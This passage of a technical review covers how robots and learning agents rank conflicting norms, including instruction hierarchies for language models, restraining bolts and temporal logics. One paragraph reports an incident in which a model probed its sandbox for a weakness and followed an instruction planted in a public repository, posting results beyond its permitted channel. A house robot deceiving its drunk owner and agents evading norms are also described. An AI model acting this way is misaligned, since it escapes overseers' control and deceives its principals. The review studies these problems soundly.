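| An old statute admits guide dogs to food shops; a new one bans all animals | Ban | No answer | Guide dogs may enter |
| An old constitution protects public assembly; a new bylaw bans it in the main square | Bylaw | Constitution | Bylaw |
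| A law forbids theft; a user later orders the robot to bring both items | Fetch | Don't steal | No answer |

In the second case, two of the three maxims favour the bylaw, but most courts would apply the constitution. They normally rank laws by authority first and use the other two maxims to settle conflicts between laws of equal standing. For the first case, lawyers have another maxim, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. Courts treat this as a presumption about what the legislature meant, so the new statute can still exclude guide dogs if it does so clearly.

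A program can sometimes tell from the norms themselves which one is more specific. If one norm applies whenever an animal enters and another only when a guide dog enters, the second condition implies the first, so the second norm is more specific. The theft ban and the fetching norm aren't related in this way. A norm's formula doesn't include the norm's date or author, so the system has to store them separately.

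### What removing a norm involves

A norm is harder to remove when it follows from several others. Suppose one rule forbids the robot to carry fragile goods and another says that watches count as fragile. Together they forbid carrying watches. To lift that ban, someone has to withdraw or weaken one of the two rules, and logic does not determine which. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied this problem for legal codes in the early 1980s and used a hierarchy among the regulations to guide the choice. The dialogue system avoids the problem by requiring the user to name a norm the robot actually has, but the user then has to find every norm that blocks the action.

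Alchourrón and Makinson's work led to a general theory of how a set of statements should change, which they published with Peter Gärdenfors in 1985. To revise a set by a new statement p, one removes just enough old statements to make the rest consistent with p, and then adds p. The theory's success postulate requires the result to contain p, so the new statement always overrides old ones that contradict it, as in the recency rule. Later researchers developed versions without this postulate, in which a new statement can be rejected.

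The theory suits beliefs better than norms in one respect. Contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so one must be given up, but two norms may conflict only because the robot is currently short of money. A ranking lets the robot keep both norms, and once it can afford both items, it will buy them whichever norm ranks higher. If the designer had deleted the overridden norm, the robot would not have it when the conflict ended.

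### Rankings for language models

Developers of large language models face the same question in ordinary English, because a model may receive conflicting instructions from several sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority and uses recency only within a level. The levels, from highest to lowest, are:

1. Root: fixed rules that no message can override.
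2. System: OpenAI's rules for particular products or groups of users.
3. Developer: instructions from a business that builds on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that even context can override, as when a request to talk like a pirate lifts the default against swearing.

If two instructions conflict, the one with higher authority applies, or the one in the later message if their authority is equal. Text from websites, files and tools has no authority unless a higher instruction gives it some. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes mention no change to the rule on later instructions, but both updates included small edits that they do not describe.

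This scheme would remove most of the order-dependence for the shop robot. If the ban on theft came from the developer and the other two norms from the user, the robot would never steal. A newer instruction could still override an older one only if both came from the user, so the robot would stay inside if the user taught "stay" after "fetch", and otherwise buy one item and leave.

A newer root principle does not override an older one. When the two conflict, the model should default to inaction. This works best for prohibitions, since doing nothing usually satisfies them, and OpenAI describes its root rules as mostly prohibitive. But if the principle is a duty to prevent harm, such as the vacuum cleaner's duty to people near broken glass, doing nothing can violate it.

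The exact wording of such a ranking affects which instructions apply. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines the active instructions as all those that do not conflict with an instruction of higher privilege. Under this definition, two conflicting instructions of equal privilege both stay active and the model cannot satisfy both, so the definition needs a tie-breaker such as recency. The definition also lets an overridden instruction cancel another. Suppose the system message requires English, the developer asks for French, and the user asks for British spelling. The system message overrides the developer's instruction, but that instruction still cancels the user's request because it conflicts with the request and has higher privilege. Under OpenAI's rule, an instruction gives way only to a higher one that is itself applicable, so the user gets British spelling.

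*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that even assigning each source a single level of authority is too coarse. Someone who may direct a task does not necessarily have the right to suspend it or change its terms, and recency alone does not determine which instruction governs. The paper recounts an incident, reported by OpenAI, in which a long-running model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed an instruction in a public code repository to submit the results there. The repository had no authority over the model, but a pure recency rule would have favoured its instruction.

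Tests suggest that models follow such rankings unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between system and user instructions, such as those over formatting and word choice. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the source made no difference. In the Gemma-4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight.

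Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user over the system message, but its internal activations contained information about which it would follow. Altering those activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2 to 53 percent. This is an early result, from one model and four conflicts. None of the conflicts concerned safety, where a model might behave differently.

OpenAI reports that its models' compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026. These are the company's own measurements and cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so they do not show how often a model correctly follows the later of two equal instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier tests and describes none that focuses on this question. In an ordinary conversation the system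 message comes first, so a model that favours the user and one that favours the latest message behave alike. A test has to vary the order and the source separately to tell them apart.

### Which norms should newer ones be unable to override?

The recency rule is simple, and it lets people correct a mistake without remembering every earlier norm or knowing how the robot ranks them. It is also dangerous, because anyone who can speak to the robot can override its existing norms. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest allowing only trusted users to remove norms and making some moral norms impossible to remove.

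Under the recency rule, a protected norm needs a protected rank as well as protection against removal. Otherwise, a user who cannot delete the ban on theft can still add "leave the store while holding everything" above it, and the robot will steal. With protected ranks, new norms can enter at the top of the unprotected group, as user instructions do in OpenAI's scheme. The drawback is that a mistake in a protected norm stays until someone with enough authority corrects it.

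An agent with protected norms will sometimes refuse an order. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. They count this as a justified exception to the norm of obeying the owner. In another example, a house robot ignores a request for a third beer and goes to recharge, relying on its owner being too drunk to notice. Both robots disobey the latest order, so an observer needs to know their reasons to tell the cases apart.

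Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured what such refusals cost in a simulated rescue. A user orders an agent to save one of five victims on a grid of 400 cells before a deadline, and a standing norm forbids entering any of five hazard zones. The agents differ in whether they respect the norm and whether they stop for other victims. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each on the same 1,000 scenarios. In the version where crossing a hazard takes no extra time, the results were:

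| Agent | Avoids hazards | Stops for other victims | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Deontic | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The deontic agent missed almost 19 percent of its assigned rescues because it respected the norm. Most of these victims were probably inside the hazard zones. The five 16-cell zones cover about 18 percent of the grid on average, allowing for overlap, so a randomly placed victim would be inside one about 18 percent of the time. Under the recency rule, the user's order would outrank the older ban and the agent would enter the zones. Whether it should depends on what the ban protects. Few people would want the ban to outrank a life if it only prevents some damage to the vehicle.

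When each hazard cell added five units of travel time, the deontic agent saved 81.3 percent of assigned victims, compared with 72.6 percent for the amoral agent. The norm kept it off slow routes that the amoral agent took without counting the delay. A standing norm can therefore also help an agent carry out an order when the agent plans badly.

The utilitarian agents abandoned many assigned victims for a different reason. They decide whether to stop for someone by comparing the present with the moment just after they pick that person up. Picking up a victim adds 50 points, and the comparison ends before the assigned victim's deadline can pass, so their low scores partly reflect how short a time they look ahead. The dutiful agent also checks that the assigned rescue is still possible. Without the time penalty, it saved an average of 1.54 victims per run, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic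 agent.

Refusing an order because a norm forbids it also differs from departing from an order to do more good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rules out the second as a general aim for its models, which should follow the chain of command instead of independently pursuing the company's goal of benefiting humanity. Even the dutiful agent goes further than this, since it stops to save people without being told to.

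## Can a learning agent respect ranked norms?

The planners described so far know the transition function T, so they can work out the consequences of an action before choosing it. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such model and learns from what happens when it acts. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves the estimate towards what it has just seen:

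Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

A norm's automaton still works for a learning agent, because the automaton only has to read each step as it happens. But the agent discovers that an action breaks a norm only by taking the action and receiving the penalty. Q-learning also maximises a single total reward, so someone has to turn the ranking of the norms into numbers.

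### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a restraining bolt as a list of temporal formulas, each with a reward. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. Whenever the trajectory so far satisfies a formula, the bolt gives the agent that formula's reward. It also gives the agent the current state of each formula's automaton, so the agent learns on the same combined states that a planner would use.

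The bolt and the agent can have different sensors. For example, a robot at a party senses where the drinks and guests are, and the bolt requires it to serve each guest one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. Only the bolt's sensors can identify the guests and their ages. De Giacomo and colleagues state a theorem that the agent can still learn an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own state and the automaton states.

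The proof requires these states to contain enough information to predict what the bolt will observe next, but the theorem omits this condition. If guests of different ages swap places unseen, the robot cannot tell who is a minor until it has served the wrong person.

In one test, an agent playing the video game Breakout had to clear columns of bricks from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move its paddle, which trained for an hour on 20 bricks, and for one that could also shoot, which trained for five minutes on 24 bricks. In another test, a robot on a grid of 35 cells had to visit coloured cells in a fixed order. The researchers chose time limits long enough for the agent to find a policy that satisfied the formula, so the tests don't show how reliably it learns in less time.

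### Why an agent rewarded for compliance may stall

Rewarding compliance can give an agent a reason to prolong its run. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through an example with their simulated merchant. He earns 50 for each resource he gathers and 100 for each one he sells. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the bolt pays r for every step without a violation. He starts in a dangerous area and has three options:

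| What the merchant does | Reward from the task | Steps with reward r |
|---|---|---|
| Sells ore only | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 10 |
| Sells ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | 9 |
| Stays in danger until his injuries end the run | −50γ¹⁵ | 15 |

With γ at 0.9, the first option beats the second only if r is above 103.1 and beats the third only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes it beat both.

This calculation deducts only one step's reward for cutting wood. Under the paper's definition, the compliance formula stays false after a violation, so the merchant would also lose every later reward. An r just above 22.0 would then deter him. But if he can wait a step and still fight his way out, waiting becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 21.6. Any reward large enough to stop him cutting wood therefore also gives him a reason to stall.

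De Giacomo and colleagues also allow the agent to receive a formula's reward only at the end of a run, which would remove this reason. But then a merchant who had cut one tree would have lost the whole reward and would have no reason to spare the next.

Normative restraining bolts instead impose a penalty when a violation specification becomes true. The specification stays true after the first violation, so the program resets its automaton after each one. For a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its start state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can violate it again at the next step.

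In one test, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area but could avoid a second. He avoided the second, which Neufeld and colleagues say he would not have done without the resets. They set the penalties by hand, at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for keeping his goods when attacked.

### Computing weights from a ranking

The 2025 version, ordered normative restraining bolts, takes a ranking of the norms and computes the penalties. Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective that receives −1 for every violation. The agent learns a Q-function for each norm and one for its task, then takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

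Q(s, a) + r₁ · Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N · Q_N(s, a)

The weights r₁ to r_N are calculated before training. Every policy has a list of values, one for each norm and one for the task. Convex hull value iteration keeps every list that would be best under some choice of weights, whereas ordinary value iteration fixes the weights and keeps only the best total for each state. For each action, the convex hull method combines the lists of the possible next states and adds the immediate rewards. It then pools the results for all actions and discards any list that would not be best under any weights.

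From the policies that remain, the program selects the one that comes first in a lexicographic comparison, π*. A linear program then finds the smallest weights that make π* win:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to w · V(π*, s) ≥ w · V(π, s) + ε

Here w is the list (r₁, …, r_N, 1), V(π, s) is the list of values of policy π from state s, and ε is a small positive margin. All the weights must be positive, and the condition must hold for every other remaining policy π and every possible starting state s.

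An invented example shows what these weights mean. Suppose that being on time ranks above avoiding danger, and the merchant has three plans:

| Plan | Times late | Dangerous areas entered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross one dangerous area | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Cross two dangerous areas | 0 | 2 | 150 |
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking selects the first plan. This plan scores higher than the second only if the weight on danger is above 50. It already scores higher than staying at home because of the task reward, so the weight on lateness can be tiny. With weights of 1 for lateness and 51 for danger, the first plan totals 49, the second 48 and staying at home −1.

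So the higher-ranked norm gets the smaller weight, and the weights work only for these task rewards. If prices fall to a fifth of their original level, the totals become −31, −72 and −1, so the merchant stays at home and breaks the more important norm.

Neufeld and colleagues prove four theorems:

1. If a policy is the best possible for every norm at once, it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm.
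2. Such a policy exists if, in every state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms.
3. If the norms have a complete ranking, some policy is lexicographically best, even when the norms conflict.
4. Any policy that is optimal under the computed weights is lexicographically best.

The fourth theorem assumes that the agent learns in the same environment for which the program computed the weights. Convex hull value iteration uses that environment's transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model even though the agent learns without one. By the time training begins, the program has already found the policy that the agent is supposed to learn, so a designer with an accurate model could use that policy directly.

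### The merchant's norms

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a small grid map with three sets of norms. The merchant trained for 10,000 episodes with the first set and 5,000 with each of the others:

| Norms | Weights | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; stay out of dangerous areas (lower rank) | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crosses the dangerous area on the way to the market but avoids a second one that leads to more resources |
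| Stay out of dangerous areas; hand over goods if attacked | 2.9 and 67.7 | Hands over his goods in the area he is forced to cross, and avoids the second |
| Do not cut wood; from step 15, permission to cut if he has none | 88.1 and −88.1 | Leaves the first tree, cuts the second, then stops cutting |

With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near his home until time ran out. He went to market once the sunset norm was added and ranked above the ban. As in the invented example, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller weight, so nobody can infer the ranking from the weights.

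Even on this small map, computing the two weights in the first row took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to keep can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

### Switching norms on and off

Because each norm has its own Q-function, a designer can suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to 0, and restore it later. The designer may then have to rerun the linear program, but not the slower hull calculation. The third case study uses this method to make the permission to cut wood take effect at step 15.

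However, the Q-functions predict what will happen if the agent keeps following the policy it learned in training. Suppose the designer suspends the ban on dangerous areas, and the merchant reaches the entrance to a road through two of them. His estimate of the task reward is still based on turning back before the second area, so he may undervalue the road. If the estimates are exact, the new behaviour is at least as good as the old policy under the new weights, but it may not be the best. None of the four theorems covers this case.

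### Ranked norms in Pac-Man

Larger environments need a different way to find the weights. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use neural networks to learn Pac-Man in a 5 × 18 maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating one of two power pellets. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, but a higher-ranked "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat one before the score reaches 100. To follow the ranking, Pac-Man should eat exactly one ghost.

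The hull calculation is infeasible here, so a search program tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trains agents with each combination and rates them by:

average game score + Σ b^rank · compliance

The game score is expressed as a fraction of the maximum, and compliance with a norm is 1 if the agent never violates it. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking. When b is 10, a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight decline on a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues allow this trade-off because a self-driving car that ranked avoiding collisions strictly first would never drive.

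They then trained 20 agents for each setting and ran each for 10,000 games. PPO and DQN are two standard deep learning algorithms:

| Norms and algorithm | "Hungry" violations per game | "Vegan" violations per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| Vegan, PPO | Not in force | 0.005 | 89% |
| Both, PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| Both, DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |

PPO learned nearly the intended behaviour. With the same penalties, DQN usually obeyed the lower-ranked norm and broke the higher one in 41 percent of games. So penalties that make one learning algorithm follow a ranking may not do so with another. When agents had to learn from images of the game, training on both norms together failed. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between missing a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points.

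The search also takes a lot of computing time. Each combination of penalties requires five training runs, and the longest runs take about five hours each on one processor core. At that length, 100 combinations would take about 2,500 core-hours.

### Constraints instead of penalties

A large enough task reward can always outweigh a penalty. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) instead look for the policy with the highest task reward among those that meet an obligation. In their logic, expected act utilitarianism, an agent ought to bring about whatever is true when it acts to maximise expected value. This value comes from a second reward, separate from the task reward. The designer doesn't have to write down this second reward, only the obligation, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering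 the hazard first".

Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this may be circular. The obligation was supposed to follow from the value of trajectories, but if no step-by-step reward can express the obligation, someone needs a logical formula to determine which trajectories are valuable.

The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation and improves it one state at a time:

1. It calculates the probability of meeting the obligation from each state under the current policy.
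2. It keeps the actions after which this probability is still high enough.
3. It switches to whichever of these actions brings the most task reward, if that improves on the current policy.

Makarova and Abbas prove that, without random exploration, the algorithm ends with a policy that meets the obligation and that no single permitted change can improve. A policy that differs in several states may still be better.

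The proof also has a gap. Suppose the agent is one move from its goal and can either go there or wait. Under the current policy it is certain to arrive, so waiting once doesn't lower the probability of arriving, and the second step allows it. But the updated policy waits every time, so the agent never arrives. Recalculating the probability of arriving under the whole new policy before accepting the change would prevent this.

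The tests used environments with four and six states. In the six-state environment, the algorithm without exploration missed the best policy for both obligations tested. Random exploration helped, but for the obligation to avoid the hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs even with the best setting. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms to future work.

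Hahn and colleagues (2021, 2023) apply the ranking directly to temporal objectives. Neufeld and colleagues describe the method as using lexicographic Büchi automata to learn ranked objectives from a class that includes all LTL formulas. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first objective, then the second, and so on. If the agent cannot fully meet an objective, all policies score the same on it, whereas a restraining bolt still counts the violations. Neufeld and colleagues also note that Hahn and colleagues do not address normative reasoning, which includes permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

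### Obtaining norms and preventing their avoidance

All these methods start from norms that someone has already written. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a pipeline that also helps to model the norms. Advisers representing stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement give the learning agent arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a reasoning program works out which arguments prevail. For example, an argument that there is an emergency might defeat the argument that a speed limit applies, and a further argument might restore it.

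Writing all these exceptions by hand is laborious, so a separate algorithm extracts the arguments behind the advisers' decisions from data. The thesis compares this algorithm's accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several datasets and tests the supervised agent in variants of a taxi simulation.

Alcaraz also examines norm avoidance, in which an agent gets around its norms, for instance by making a norm inapplicable instead of obeying it. The merchant who may cut wood only when he has none could throw his wood away before cutting each tree. He would never violate the norm, so counting violations would not reveal the problem. Alcaraz varies whether the agent or an outside event defeats the norm, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. Some tests add a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm, so an agent that defeats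 it may be pursuing that goal rather than avoiding the norm.

### What holds during learning

The theorems about restraining bolts concern optimal policies, which an agent reaches only after enough training. Until then, it breaks norms as it learns. In De Giacomo and colleagues' tests, the agent explored by picking a random action about one step in five. They therefore train the agent in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, and use only the finished policy in the real world. The guarantee carries over only if the simulator is accurate. Even then, the ordered bolts minimise the expected number of violations, so the agent may still break norms in a particular run.

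The Pac-Man agents have no such guarantee, because neither the search for penalties nor the neural networks are certain to find the best policy. Their violation rates were measured in only one maze.

An agent that learns in the real world needs a safeguard from its first step. A filter such as the normative supervisor can provide one, because it works regardless of what the agent has learned. But it requires advance information about which actions break a norm, and it checks only one action at a time.

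## What do richer temporal specifications gain, and what do they cost?

The norms a user can give the shop robot by speech use only a small part of VEL. In the grammar that Kasenberg and colleagues define, each norm applies one G or F to a conjunction of simple predicates such as holding(o), and the conjunction or any predicate in it can be negated. This is enough to express the ban on theft. It is also enough for "If it rains, close the windows", since G(rain → closed) is equivalent to G ¬(rain ∧ ¬closed). The grammar can't express "return what you borrow", which needs an F inside a G. Richer languages let a designer write more norms, but they can make planning slower, learning less reliable and mistakes harder for people to spot.

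### Five languages

Each language in the table adds a norm that the ones above it cannot express:

| Language | A norm it adds | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue fragment | Never leave with unpaid goods | G ¬(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid) |
| Safe and co-safe LTL | Do not touch the goods before paying | ¬holding W paid |
| Full LTL | Clean the room again and again | GF clean |
| Logics with exact time limits | Answer every customer within 2.5 seconds | G(asked → F[0, 2.5] answered) |
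| Branching-time logics | Always keep it possible to return the watch | AG EF returned |

The second norm depends on the order of events, which a single G or F cannot express. A designer can sometimes keep using the simplest language by adding a predicate that records the past. If has_paid stays true once the robot has paid, the norm can be written as G ¬(holding ∧ ¬has_paid). The predicate bought(o) in the ban on theft already works this way.

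LTL measures time in steps. If every step lasts a tenth of a second, nested X operators can express a limit of 2.5 seconds, but the formulas are long. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. In signal temporal logic (STL), the same norm is G[0, 99] a. When steps have a fixed length, exact time limits only make formulas shorter, but they add expressive power when events can happen at any moment.

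The last norm is about what the robot could do, but an LTL formula describes only what it actually does. Suppose two robots each buy a watch and keep it forever, but only the first robot's shop accepts returns. If "returned" is the only fact that concerns returns, the two trajectories satisfy the same LTL formulas. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, adds A for "on every continuation" and E for "on some continuation". AG EF returned requires that, from every state the robot can reach, some continuation leads to a return. Only the first robot meets this norm.

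CTL cannot express some LTL norms, such as FG home, "from some point on, stay at home for good". A designer who needs both this norm and one requiring that a return home always be possible has to use a larger logic, CTL*. A planner that knows its environment often needs neither CTL nor CTL*. It can work out in advance which states allow a return, label them "returnable", and plan with the ordinary LTL norm G returnable.

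### What a planner pays

In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton for an LTL formula of length n grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. A nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible transitions for the same input, needs only about 2ⁿ states. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 5 gives about 4.3 billion states in the deterministic case and 32 in the nondeterministic case.

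Part of the difference comes from whether the automaton can guess. Suppose a formula is true if the robot picks something up and an alarm sounds exactly k steps later. An automaton that can guess which pickup will set off the alarm needs only k + 2 states. A deterministic one must track whether the robot picked something up at each of the last k steps, which takes 2ᵏ + 1 states. For k = 20, that is 22 states against about a million. A planner in a random environment generally cannot rely on guesses, because it would have to make them before chance decides whether the alarm sounds.

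This formula is co-safe, so large automata already occur in the second language of the table. GF clean, which needs full LTL, has an automaton with only two states. An automaton's size depends mainly on how much the agent has to remember. The extra computation for full LTL is the search for end components.

An automaton has to count steps to track an exact time limit. At ten steps per second, a 60-second deadline takes about 600 states, and two independent deadlines of this kind allow up to 360,000 combinations of states. Branching-time formulas can take less computation to check than LTL formulas. Checking a CTL formula against a known model takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, whereas the same problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete.

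### What finite experience cannot guarantee

Richer temporal specifications can also make learning harder for an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues study when such an agent can be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it learns a policy whose chance of satisfying the norm is within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience it needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. They prove that an LTL formula has this guarantee in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true.

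A robot with two levers shows why. One lever sends it to a charging station and the other drops it into a pit, and it can't leave either place. Each pull works with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot can practise and start again, but it does not know which lever is which.

The norm F station requires it to reach the station eventually. If it keeps pulling the right lever, it is certain to succeed, and if it keeps pulling the wrong one, it is certain to fail. But after N practice pulls, the probability that neither lever has ever worked is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case the robot can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible arrangements it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it therefore needs

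½ · (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this gives 230 pulls if p is 0.01, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no number of pulls is enough for every possible value of p.

The norms G ¬pit and GF station fail in the same way. The correct lever satisfies each norm with certainty and the wrong lever never does, so the robot again has to tell the levers apart.

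A deadline changes the result. Suppose the robot must reach the station within 10 steps, and ε is 0.01. If p is below 0.001, even the right lever succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by less than ε. If p is 0.001 or more, 3,000 practice pulls show which lever is right with a probability of at least 95 percent. The robot can therefore stop after 3,000 pulls, whatever p is.

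Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on a small environment of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more experience the algorithms needed to have a 90 percent chance of learning a nearly optimal policy.

The theorem covers even the plain ban on theft, because G has no time limit. But it rules out only guarantees that hold in every environment, so an agent may still learn the ban quickly in a particular shop. It also does not apply to planners that already know the probabilities. Guarantees for every environment are possible if every run ends after a known number of steps. They are also possible with discounted rewards, because events far in the future hardly affect the total.

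Another solution is to use knowledge of the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a guarantee for all of LTL if the designer supplies one more number, roughly the expected time for the agent to visit a set of recurring states twice. In the lever example, this time grows as p shrinks, so supplying it amounts to setting a lower limit on p. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) argues that such numbers are usually unknown and aims for a weaker guarantee, that the agent approaches the best policy in the long run.

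Many practical methods use the formula's automaton to define rewards that depend on extra parameters, such as discount factors. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) classifies these rewards as proxies because they match the LTL objective only as the parameters approach a limit that is never reached.

### Answering "why" with an alternative

Advocates of temporal logic often argue that people can understand an agent's norms and ask it to justify its behaviour. The 2020 system by Kasenberg and colleagues answers questions of the form "Why ψ?", where ψ is a temporal formula about what the robot did. It works in three steps:

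1. It checks whether ψ is true of the robot's trajectory. If not, it rejects the question's premise. Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot answers that it bought the glasses.
2. It plans with ¬ψ as its only norm. If no trajectory makes ¬ψ true, it answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. Otherwise, it adds ¬ψ to the robot's norms at a priority above all the others and plans again. This produces the best trajectory on which ψ is false, and the system compares its violations with those of the real one.

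Suppose a user asks the robot why it did not leave with both items. The best alternative in which it does so is to buy the watch and walk out with the unpaid glasses. The robot answers that it could have done this, but would have broken more important rules. If the user asks how that would have been worse, the robot compares stealing the glasses with failing to bring the watch. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot admits that the best alternative, buying the watch, would have been equally good.

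The system can also find the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. Facts from one step are enough to prove that the robot broke a prohibition, for example that it was outside, holding glasses it had not bought. Proving that the robot never achieved something requires at least one fact from every step, so the evidence grows with the length of the trajectory.

The method requires a deterministic environment because it compares the real trajectory with a single alternative. It also doesn't explain why something is impossible. For example, the robot says it could not have bought everything, but not that it lacked the money. Each question can require two new rounds of planning, the second with an additional norm.

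In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants read five short conversations with the robot and rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what it was trying to communicate, that they understood how it made decisions, and that they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. There were three versions of the robot's answers:

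- The full version named the rules and alternatives in ordinary English.
- A vague version said only, for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules.
- A literal version gave the same content as the full one but inserted almost word-for-word renderings of the formulas.

| Rating | Variation due to the version | Full against vague | Full against literal |
|---|---|---|---|
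| Understood the message | 25% | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Understood the decisions | 28% | Higher (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Trust | 12% | Not significant (p = .060) | Higher (p = .004) |

The ratings did not differ significantly between the vague and literal versions, so adding the content without good English brought no clear benefit. Kasenberg and colleagues later warned that the study does not support the explanation algorithm, since all three versions used it and differed mainly in their wording. The study also measured whether people felt they understood the robot, but did not ask them to predict what it would do next.

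A newer approach explains single actions instead of whole trajectories. The normative narrator by Neufeld and van Berkel can explain why its taxi drove to the shelter instead of the passenger's destination. It first lists the facts, obligations and number of violations for each action. It then traces how each norm came into force (for example, because a hurricane counts as an emergency) and gives the ranking of values that broke the tie. The designer writes the English for each rule in advance, so the sentences are readable, but the program cannot check that they match the rules.

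### How well people read formulas

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a temporal formula allows. They showed 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan that satisfied it would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

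The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50 percent.

The errors were also dangerous, because participants usually misjudged specifications that allowed a loss, although they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan, although the question is about all plans. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

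Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. This result weakens any inference from the 2019 ratings, because clearer English can make people feel they understand a norm without improving their judgment of it.

The task was new to the participants and harder than many practical ones. Accuracy was higher in the data that Siu and colleagues reanalysed from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). Those participants had all studied logic or worked with LTL, and they only had to decide whether a given trajectory satisfied an LTL formula. Even they were less reliable at recognising trajectories that broke the formula. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example trajectories beside a specification, but they did not test this. The 2020 system does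 something similar when it describes an alternative.

Specialists also make mistakes. The 2020 paper appears to mistranslate "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" as ∀o.G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o)), which means that the robot did not leave with any item. The robot did leave with the glasses, so under this formula the system should have rejected the question's premise. The correct formula starts with ∃o, which means that there is at least one item the robot did not leave with.

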